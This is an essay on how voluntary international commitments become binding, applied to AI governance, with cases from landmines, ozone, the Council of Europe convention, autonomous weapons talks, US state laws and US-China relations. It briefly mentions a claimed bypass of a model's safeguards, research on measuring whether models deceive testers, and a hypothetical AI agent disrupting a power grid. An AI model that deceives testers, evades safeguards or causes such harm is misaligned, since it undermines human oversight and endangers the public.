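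Governments often have good reasons to prefer soft law. They can agree on it faster, keep more of their independence, and revise it easily when they learn more. Easy revision matters a lot in AI, where a testing rule from 2023 would already be badly out of date. But a new government can abandon a soft commitment almost as easily. Abbott and colleagues observe that even a declaration without legal force can shape expectations over time and lead to a more binding agreement, though they don't think more law is always better.

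### Landmines: leaving the consensus forum

The fastest example of a voluntary commitment becoming binding began in May 1996, when a conference in Geneva ended without a ban on anti-personnel mines, although more than 40 states wanted one. The conference was reviewing the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so a few reluctant governments could keep the rules weak for everyone.

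Canada responded by inviting the states that favoured a ban to a separate meeting in Ottawa that October. Maslen and Herby (1998), who were both on the Red Cross delegation, describe what followed in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*. At the closing session, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked all governments to come back before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. This surprised his guests, because only about 50 governments had publicly supported a total ban and many people thought the weak rules from Geneva were the best they could get.

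Several countries then shared the work. Austria circulated a draft within weeks and discussed it with 111 governments in Vienna in February 1997. Germany held a meeting on verification in April. In June, 97 governments signed a declaration in Brussels that set out the essential elements of the ban and sent the Austrian draft to a final negotiation in Oslo. In December, 14 months after Axworthy's challenge, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa, according to Arms Control Today's *122 States Sign Ottawa Landmine Treaty*.

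The rules that Norway wrote for the Oslo conference were probably the most important contribution by any host. If consensus failed, a two-thirds majority could decide. Only states that had endorsed the Brussels declaration could vote, and the others could attend as observers. A government therefore had to accept the aim of a total ban before it could help write the details.

The United States took part and asked for exceptions that would let it keep mines in Korea, keep a weapon that scattered anti-personnel mines among anti-tank mines, and withdraw if attacked. Velin (1997), in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, reports that the chairman, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, judged where the majority stood without ever calling a vote. The Americans left when they saw that they would lose. African countries, about a third of the participants, were firmly against exceptions. If 90 states vote under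 a two-thirds rule, 31 of them can block an amendment, so a group of that size could block one almost alone.

Delegates also expected China and Russia to stay out whatever the text said, which gave them another reason to refuse the American terms. Weakening the text would have brought in one major power at most. The reluctant governments could also point to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva as an alternative forum, but according to Arms Control Today, its consensus rule made an early result there unlikely.

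Verification nearly divided the supporters of the landmine ban. Some governments wanted detailed inspections, as in disarmament treaties, while others wanted a clear prohibition first. The Red Cross favoured as much verification as possible but advised governments not to delay the ban over it, because states had largely respected earlier bans on particular weapons without inspectors. The final treaty relies mainly on national reports and on procedures for clarifying doubts about compliance. It entered into force on 1 March 1999, six months after the fortieth ratification.

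More than 160 states eventually joined, and members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, China, Russia, India and Pakistan never joined. The ban still had some influence on American policy. In 2014 the Obama administration gave up using these mines outside Korea. Donald Trump reversed that policy in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022 but sent mines to Ukraine in 2024.

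The treaty has since lost members because Russia is not a party to it. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland early in 2026. All five border Russia and decided after its invasion of Ukraine that they could not give up a weapon their neighbour was using. So states can write a treaty without the major powers, but some may leave it when one of those powers threatens them.

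The Ottawa process is an encouraging precedent for a middle power, but its incentives carry over poorly to AI. A country that cleared its own minefields became safer even if the United States kept its stockpile, whereas a country without a frontier developer gains very little by banning a kind of AI training that nobody does there. The process also had no single hub. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Adoption of the Convention*, an official history, credits a core group of states, including Mexico, the Philippines and Switzerland, working with campaigners and the Red Cross. Canada set the deadline and hosted the signing, and left much of the rest to other governments.

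### The ozone layer: a vague treaty, then a precise one

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which was legally binding but committed its members to little beyond research, cooperation and "appropriate measures". It did not require them to cut any particular chemical. Two months later British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

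The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. It required members to freeze their use of five CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s, and to freeze their use of three related chemicals called halons. The obligation was as legally binding as before but more precise, so a government could now check a country's figures against a number and a date.

The negotiators also ensured that the protocol could not take effect without the main consuming countries, by requiring 11 ratifications from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986. If a treaty on frontier AI required ratification by states with two-thirds of the capacity of the largest AI clusters, it could not take effect without the United States, which has three-quarters of that capacity, even if China and every other country ratified it. By contrast, the World AI Cooperation Organisation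 needs ratification by any three states.

A country that refused to join the protocol would gradually lose its customers and suppliers for the chemicals. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol's entry into force, and later had to stop exporting to them as well.

Poorer countries objected that they had done little to cause the problem and could not afford the new technology. The protocol already gave them an extra ten years to comply, but China and India still refused to join. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund, financed by richer countries, to cover poorer countries' extra costs of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The timing is good evidence that the fund mattered, although the threat of trade restrictions was also growing.

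Members could tighten the limits without starting again. A two-thirds majority that also represented half of members' consumption could speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list, and the decision bound even those who voted against it. Abbott and colleagues add that members later developed a procedure for dealing with non-compliance, which falls short of a court but appears to have had some effect on conduct.

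Verification under the Montreal Protocol was unusually good because anyone with the right instruments can measure ozone-depleting gases in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. Scientists expect ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

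A few companies made most CFCs, as a few make frontier models, but CFCs were an easier problem in one important way, because their producers could develop substitutes and sell those instead. An AI developer that gave up a dangerous capability would often have nothing comparable to sell. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, supported international limits from 1986. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, so American producers also had an interest in foreign rivals facing similar rules.

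Climate diplomacy shows that following a framework convention with a protocol is not enough by itself. Governments agreed a general framework convention in 1992 and a precise protocol in Kyoto in 1997, both modelled on the ozone treaties. But Kyoto had no trade measures comparable to those in the ozone treaties, and cutting fossil fuels was far more expensive than replacing CFCs. The United States signed but never ratified, and Canada withdrew. Anyone who proposes a framework convention on AI with protocols to follow should explain why the result would be more like the ozone treaties than like Kyoto.

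### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024, and describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. Progress has been slow so far. By December 2026 the convention had been open for 27 months, whereas the landmine treaty took 15 months from signature to entry into force and needed 40 ratifications.

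Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The others include the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada, Switzerland and Israel. Only the European Union had ratified, on 15 May, according to a leaflet the Council of Europe issued after Albania signed.

The EU's ratification counts towards the five that the convention needs, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states. According to the Council of Europe, the convention enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after the fifth ratification. Even if four more states, at least three of them Council of Europe members, ratified on 10 December 2026, the convention would not be in force until 1 April 2027.

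The EU joined as a single party, which also removes the most obvious candidates for ratification. All 27 EU countries belong to the Council of Europe, but none is listed separately in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Of the other 19 member states, 15 have signed. They include Britain and Switzerland, which both want to lead the world's discussion of AI and could supply two of the three missing ratifications.

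Ratification may not change much for companies. The convention applies to public authorities, but each party can choose whether to apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or address the risks through other measures. Norway chose direct application when it signed, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the principles to companies through its existing AI Act. The EU's ratification, which was the first, therefore created an international duty but added little to what developers in Europe have to do.

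A government also loses nothing by waiting to ratify. The convention has no trade measures and no fund, and companies from states that stay out can sell their products in the same places as companies from states that join. It also covers a wide range of issues, including the effects of AI on rights, courts and elections. States may have been willing to sign partly because the text was general enough to fit their existing laws, which would explain why they see little urgency in ratifying it.

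### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The CCW, the forum that failed to ban landmines, has spent even longer on weapons that can select and attack targets without a human decision. Its members agreed in 2013 to discuss them. Experts met informally each year from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and a formal group of government experts then took over. In 2023 the members told the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding the instrument's legal nature in advance (United Nations, 2025).

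Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, went to the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 with a proposal to begin negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. The United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported.

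Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording changed during the last night of talks. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he is not neutral, but the news agencies describe the same outcome. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By the early hours of Saturday, this had become an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2:00 the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 the reference to prohibitions was gone and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

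The members finally agreed on 21 November to draft a set of rules by consensus within two years. This goes slightly further than drafting elements of rules, but they have not decided whether the rules will be binding, and any member can still block the result.

Consensus becomes much harder to reach as membership grows. The CCW has 128 members, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). If each member had only a 1% chance of objecting to a text, independently of the others, the chance of no objections would be 0.99<sup>128</sup>, or about 28%, so a proposal with almost universal support would fail nearly three times out of four. Real objections are not independent, and small states will often give way under pressure, but Russia and the United States don't have to.

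Switzerland could do little about this, although the conference met in Geneva and a Swiss diplomat, Julien Thoeni, chaired it. He called the result a significant achievement for a divided world. Keeping the talks alive was perhaps the most a chair could have done under that rule.

Some observers and former military officers now suggest moving negotiations on autonomous weapons outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), as Canada did for landmines in 1996. The 100 or so countries that want binding rules could probably produce a treaty quickly, but they would have difficulty enforcing it as well as getting the main producers to join. An inspector can recognise a landmine, but a software update could let a drone that needed human approval for each attack operate without it. A treaty without the main producers would have to rely on stigma, which is hard to create when nobody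 can tell whether an autonomous weapon was used.

### From a pledge in Seoul to law in three American states

Legislators can also turn a voluntary commitment into domestic law, without a treaty. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. On 29 September 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish such frameworks. New York followed that December with its RAISE Act, which has similar main terms.

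| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The same thresholds |
| Safety framework | Must publish and follow it | Must publish and follow it |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours |
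| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

California also protects employees who report serious dangers. Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, effective at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

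All three laws raise the level of obligation, because a developer that ignores its own framework can now face a penalty. They add much less precision. California requires a company to define thresholds for catastrophic risk and explain how it will respond, but the company chooses the thresholds. It may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Delegation increases most in Illinois, where an outsider will check what the company has done. The fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading companies.

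The idea of a legal duty predates the Seoul summit. In February 2024, more than three months before the meeting, the California senator Scott Wiener introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to write and follow a safety protocol. He could have modeled this requirement on the frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI had published in 2023. The governor vetoed the bill that September, after strong opposition from technology companies to its provisions, which also included liability for serious harm. By the time Wiener had rewritten SB 53 in 2025, the EU had also put frameworks into its Code of Practice.

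The strongest argument for the summit's influence is that it made the second attempt at legislation easier. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published frameworks in February 2025, within days of the deadline they had accepted in Seoul. The most important American developers then had frameworks, which made it harder to oppose a law requiring what they were already doing. In its findings for SB 53, the California legislature described publishing these frameworks as an existing industry best practice, and added that not every developer's reporting was good enough. This supports the view that the pledge led to a common practice, which then became law. But the legislature credited the developers, not the summit, and several of them might have published anyway.

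The Seoul pledge therefore probably influenced the details and timing of the American state laws, but it was probably not the reason the states legislated. Showing that it had a larger role would require records in which legislators or company lobbyists said the pledge had changed their position. Even if it did have a larger role, Britain and South Korea, the hosts who obtained the pledge, had no control over the resulting laws, because politicians in California, New York and Illinois decided which parts of it to enforce.

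### The cases compared

The table compares the five cases on six conditions that might explain why some commitments became binding and others did not.

| Condition | Landmines | Ozone | AI convention | Autonomous weapons | State AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow object | Yes, one type of weapon | Yes, eight chemicals at first | No, AI's effects on rights, democracy and law | Partly, the definition is in dispute | Yes, frameworks and incident reports |
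| Few indispensable states | No single state; major powers stayed out | Yes, and they joined | Yes, for frontier AI; the US has only signed | Yes, and several oppose binding rules | One state, California, reaches most US developers |
| Cost of staying out | Mostly stigma | Loss of trade | Almost none | Almost none | A developer must give up business in the state |
| Means of verification | National reports; mines are visible | Trade data and air measurements | National reports | Very weak | Published texts; audits in Illinois from 2028 |
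| Voting rule | Two-thirds if consensus failed | Two-thirds, with a test of consumption, to tighten limits | Broad agreement on the text; five ratifications | Consensus | Legislative majority |
| Permanent follow-up | Regular meetings of members | Regular meetings, secretariat and fund | Conference of parties, once in force | Expert talks until 2028 | State officials and courts |
| Result by late 2026 | Binding on most states, with five recent withdrawals | Binding on all UN members | Not in force | No rule yet | Binding on large developers, or due to be |

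A narrow scope is the factor with the most consistent support. All three cases that produced binding rules had one, and the AI convention, which is the broadest, has stalled. The voting rule also seems to matter. Under consensus rules, 100 countries could not get a mandate to negotiate, while a similar number wrote the landmine treaty in under a year. But majority voting only helps to produce a text. The 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons had a narrow scope and majority voting, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

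The consequences of staying out appear to matter more for changing how reluctant states behave. The ozone treaties had the strongest penalties for outsiders and the widest membership, and they also paid poorer countries to join. A landmine treaty evidently did not need strong verification, though such verification helped the ozone regime find a violation 30 years later. Permanent follow-up is the least informative of these conditions, because the autonomous weapons talks have had plenty of it without producing a binding agreement.

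Five cases are very weak evidence that these conditions matter. Six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and the table contains only five of those combinations, so many different explanations fit the same results. The conditions also tend to occur together. Governments write precise rules and accept majority votes more readily when a problem is cheap to solve, as CFCs turned out to be, so the low cost may be the real cause of success. Chance also played a part in the landmine campaign. Diana, Princess of Wales, who had supported the ban, died the day before the Oslo conference opened, and her death drew the world's press to the subject.

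The choice of cases is another problem. Landmines and ozone are in the table because they are famous successes. The AI cases are only a few years old, and in 1986 the Vienna Convention on ozone would also have looked like a vague treaty that was not yet in force. A proper test would take every attempt since 1945 to regulate a dangerous technology internationally, including the many forgotten ones, and compare those that led to binding rules with those that did not.

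## What the United States and China can grant or withhold

Many countries could give up their own landmines even if the major powers did not, but few have any frontier AI to give up. The most serious objection to a third-country hub is therefore that if two countries control a technology, no other country can host its regulation, because it has neither the models to test nor jurisdiction over their developers. By the United Nations panel's figures, the United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, and their companies make almost all the leading models.

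The two countries don't control everything that goes into a model. The panel also found that a few countries control critical parts of the supply chain for AI chips. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the smallest circuits on them. In principle, Taiwan and the Netherlands could use this control to demand a say in the rules. So far it has mostly served the United States, which persuaded the Dutch government in 2019 to stop ASML from shipping its most advanced machines to China.

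### The American hold on two models

On 2 June 2026 Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that invites developers to show their most capable models to the federal government early. A developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before passing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The director of the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, decides which models the scheme covers, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The scheme is voluntary, and one clause rules out using it to create a mandatory licence.

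Other governments can take part only if Washington accepts them as trusted partners. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers, but not with foreign institutes. A British or Swiss tester that wanted to apply the same threshold could not find out what it was. NIST has only a consultative role, and Brookings found it unclear whether the scheme would connect with NIST's existing testing centre.

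Ten days later the administration imposed a licence requirement anyway, on two Anthropic models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that nobody could export Mythos 5 or Fable 5, or give a foreigner access to them inside the United States, without a licence. According to an official cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the administration acted because another company had claimed that it could get round the safeguards on Mythos, and Anthropic had refused a request to pause the release.

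Anthropic disputed the government's reason but obeyed. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wrote that it understood the complaint was about Fable, and that the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

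The administration retreated in two steps. It let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies on 26 June, then lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

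Being a US ally did little to protect access to American models. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost the model along with everyone else. Keir Starmer's government asked the White House for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The source was anonymous, so the wording deserves some caution, but no exemption followed. After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, but the directive took it away within days.

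The hold also showed that this power is clumsy to use, because it cut off American customers as well as foreign ones. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter against it. Export lawyers doubted that it was legal, since a foreign user reaches a model over the internet and nothing physically leaves the country. A future administration might hesitate to repeat it. But a hub's testers need steady access, and even a hold of less than three weeks would be long enough for them to miss a release.

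Access can also disappear without an order. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without submitting it to the British institute, though it gave similar American bodies access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, responded that any British AI strategy relying on the institute beyond the next two years "is unserious" (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). That seems too strong, because OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6.2 Astra to test ten weeks later, but Britain's access evidently varies between companies and over time.

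The University of Surrey advises mid-sized countries to negotiate guarantees of access with other governments rather than rely on commercial contracts. Lutnick proposed something similar at the G7 summit in June, privileged access for "trusted partners", according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. An aspiring hub that received American models because Washington trusted it would have more to test, but it would find it harder to convince Beijing that it was neutral.

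### Pax Silica and the UN dialogue

The United States also convenes its own group, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025. It aims to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI infrastructure and rare earths. Its declaration is not binding and concerns supply chains, not model safety. Ten new partners joined at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24. They included Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union, which signed while the American government was still withholding Anthropic's best models from them.

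Governments evidently thought a place in the American supply chain was worth having even on those terms. At a Brookings discussion a month later, specialists reported that many signatories wanted reassurance about future access to American models. Several also asked what Pax Silica had to offer, as it has no public plan and little money. The State Department expected to make three grants of between $1 million and $50 million each, starting with a pilot project in Panama's ports. Participants also worried that Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organisation would split governments into two camps, though Kazakhstan belongs to both.

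Washington put less effort into the United Nations. It sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, to speak at the Geneva dialogue in July, and she talked about adoption and economic growth. The administration had already refused to sign the Paris declaration and voted against the UN's scientific panel. A low-level delegation lets American officials hear what others want, but it can't commit its government to much.

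### China's forums and China's models

China's government supports the UN's work on AI and has also set up its own organisation. It endorsed the declarations at the Bletchley and Paris summits but not the Seoul statement on severe risks, and it does not belong to the network of testing institutes that Britain coordinates. Two of the 40 scientists on the UN panel are Chinese, the same number as from the United States. During the AI for Good summit in Geneva, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models. A third country that wanted China to take part in testing would probably do better to start at the UN than with a group of American allies.

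China can also withhold access to its models. Foreign testers have been able to study many of its best models because the developers published the weights, but Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting overseas access to the most capable ones. Restrictions would affect only later models, but a hub would most need to study those.

Chinese officials have also expressed concern about whether the United States sufficiently regulates its most advanced AI, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint, an Indian news site. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping urged safeguards at the White House in September while Trump resisted curbs. Yet according to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, China has not said publicly what it wants from bilateral talks, which has left the United States to shape much of the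 agenda. A mediator can't draft a compromise without knowing what China wants.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technology specialists from the National Security Council and the State Department, while China sent officials from its foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, partly blame the mismatched delegations for the lack of progress. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after Biden left office.

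Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to try again, and their governments published the terms after Xi's visit to Washington in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a further exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House published the same three points. It also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained what would count as an incident or what each government would have to tell the other.

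After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, most of the news came from interviews. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, Voice of America reported that month (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and the Chinese account was that AI should stay "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026).

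| Subject | Form | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments' written summaries, September | An agenda |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments' written summaries, September | A definition of an incident, and any duty to report one |
| Crisis communication between armed forces | China's written summary, September | The memorandum itself, promised "as soon as possible" |
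| Guardrails for AI | Trump's remarks, November | Any content |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's interview, November | A text, and a list of the decisions it covers |

The Lima statement was narrower than Bessent's but easier for a general to apply, because launching a nuclear weapon is one identifiable decision, while "military decisions" could include anything from firing a missile to ordering fuel. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Goodwill was also limited, since the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

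### Whether direct talks leave room for a host

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, without needing a third country to bring them together. A direct line is also better than any host in an emergency. If an AI agent running on American servers began to disrupt a Chinese power grid, officials in the two countries would want to reach each other within minutes.

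But other governments learn nothing from a bilateral channel, and the EU would not have heard about the Hugging Face break-in any sooner through one. MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to cover cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, and to leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. Their plan would probably keep the talks going, but it excludes the subjects on which most other countries depend on the two powers, and those countries would still need somewhere to raise them.

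Hosts often reply that rivals talk more easily on neutral ground, and recent trade diplomacy offers some support. Between May and October 2025, American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur rather than in Washington or Beijing. But none of the hosts controlled the terms, and the talks moved so easily between cities that no single venue seems to have been essential. Hosting did not earn Switzerland much gratitude either. Less than three months after the Geneva round, Trump put a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, which he later reduced.

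### Helsinki, Vienna and Geneva in the Cold War

The American and Soviet governments relied on neutral cities for two decades of nuclear arms talks. In Geneva in June 1963, they agreed to set up their first emergency line, a teleprinter link. Its main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, but the countries along the route had no say in the content of the messages.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), about long-range missiles and defences against them, opened in Helsinki in November 1969. Sessions alternated between Helsinki and Vienna, the capitals of two neutral countries that both the United States and the Soviet Union could accept. Finland and Austria supplied security, privacy and a routine. Delegations stayed for months at a time, and their members could sound each other out over dinner without either government having to negotiate in the other's capital.

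Neither host wrote the terms. When the talks stalled, Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, settled the central questions with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in Washington. The head of the American delegation, Gerard Smith, learned of their May 1971 deal only shortly before the public did. The delegations still had to turn the deal into a detailed text, and Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the agreements in Moscow a year later. So even at the high point of neutral hosting, the breakthrough came from direct talks between the two powers.

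Geneva's record shows the same limits. In July 1982 the chief negotiators on medium-range missiles, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk in the Jura mountains near the city, but both governments rejected it. In November 1983 the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks after American missiles began to arrive in West Germany, and Switzerland could not bring it back. Negotiations resumed in Geneva in 1985, once the two governments wanted them, and led to a treaty that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in Washington in 1987.

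Neutral countries had more influence when they were parties to a negotiation. In May 1969, Finland offered to host a conference on European security. That process produced the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. Thirty-five states took part, and neutral governments, including those of Finland, Austria and Switzerland, drafted compromises between the Eastern and Western blocs. A Swiss or British host could hope to play a similar role in an AI agreement among many states, but not in one between Washington and Beijing.

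Sweden took another route, through science. In 1976 it proposed that experts meeting in Geneva work out how to detect nuclear tests with a worldwide network of earthquake sensors. Swedish scientists chaired the group for twenty years, and dozens of countries exchanged data in its trials. The monitoring system in the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests grew out of this work. The network now operates, but the treaty is not in force because states including the United States and China have signed but not ratified it. A neutral country can therefore help build a verification method that both sides use and still fail to get either to accept the rule.

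### Singapore and Switzerland

Singapore has come closest to this approach in AI. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Many of them were already coming to the city for a large machine-learning conference that week. Their report, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, sorts the research into assessing risks, building systems that are trustworthy from the start, and keeping control of them after release. It gives particular attention to work that competitors have reason to share. For instance, a company that learns how to measure whether a model can deceive its testers loses little if its rivals learn to do the same.

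The participants agreed on research priorities but not on limits, which is probably why they could agree at all. Nobody has shown that a laboratory moved money or staff because of the document, so it doesn't yet count as an influential norm. Neutral ground was still a good choice for the meeting. American and Chinese scientists could attend without instructions from their governments, and visas and suspicion of technology transfer would have made the meeting hard to hold in either country.

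Singapore managed this without a formal policy of neutrality, and later signed the Pax Silica declaration. Switzerland has such a policy, which the European powers recognised in 1815, and it has represented American interests in Iran since 1980. But neutrality helps a host only while both sides believe in it. After Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia declared Switzerland no longer neutral and refused to let it represent Ukrainian interests in Moscow. If Switzerland joined American controls on AI chips, it could expect a similar reaction from China.

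Countries that stay outside such arrangements also risk restrictions. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. It exempted 18 allies and partners, but not Switzerland. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before it would have taken effect.

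## What a country would have to build and pay for

Even a country that both the United States and China trust has to supply the laws, premises, staff and money. For a permanent organisation, the legal work comes first, because it can't rent an office or employ anyone until the host country's law recognises it.

### A headquarters agreement, clause by clause

Host states grant this recognition in a headquarters agreement. The UK Government's *Host Country Agreement* (2024) with the European Forest Institute, an international research body that was opening a British office, is short and fairly typical. The *Decision on Privileges and Immunities* (2018) of the Seoul-based Global Green Growth Institute lists what states commonly grant, including the main protections in the UK agreement.

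Article 3 gives the institute legal personality, so it can sign contracts, own property and go to court in its own name. Article 4 protects it from lawsuits over its official activities and from the seizure of its assets. The exceptions are traffic accidents, counter-claims in cases the institute started, arbitration awards it agreed in advance to accept, and cases where it waives its immunity. If an AI developer lent an unreleased model to an organisation with this protection and the model leaked, the developer could not sue in a British court unless the organisation waived its immunity. The developer would therefore want an arbitration clause in the contract before lending the model.

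Article 5 makes the premises inviolable. Police need permission from the head of the office to enter, though firefighters can presume they have it. In return, the institute must not shelter anyone who is avoiding arrest. Article 6 lets the institute use encryption and forbids interception of its official communications.

The institute pays no direct taxes or customs duties, and it can reclaim value added tax on large purchases. Staff at its British office pay no British income tax on their salaries unless they are British nationals or permanent residents.

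Article 14 exempts members' representatives from immigration restrictions, but Article 13 preserves Britain's right to take any measure it "considers useful to safeguard national security". Few governments would worry about this clause in an agreement on forestry, but in an AI organisation with Chinese, Russian or Iranian members, it could let the host turn a delegate away without breaking the agreement. Those members would probably demand a narrower clause.

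If Britain and the institute disagree about what the agreement means, three arbitrators decide. Either side may have to wait three months before it can ask an outsider to fill an empty place on the panel, which is too slow to help a delegate who needs a visa for next week's meeting.

### Iran's choice of ambassador in 2014

The 1947 agreement between the United States and the United Nations has stronger wording on entry. It forbids American authorities to obstruct the travel of members' representatives to the UN, whatever their governments' relations with the United States. In 2014 Iran chose Hamid Aboutalebi as its UN ambassador. He had links to the students who took American diplomats hostage in Tehran in 1979, although he said he had only translated for them. Congress unanimously passed a law to keep him out, and Barack Obama signed it in April.

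The United States has long claimed a security exception, based on a reservation that Congress attached when it approved the agreement. Iran complained to the UN committee on host country relations, which took no action. In early 2015 Iran appointed someone else.

A host country can keep out the representative a hostile state has chosen, even under a strict agreement with the organisation, because the host's legislature can override the agreement and the organisation has no quick remedy. A state that doubts the host's promises will look at how the host has treated unwelcome visitors before.

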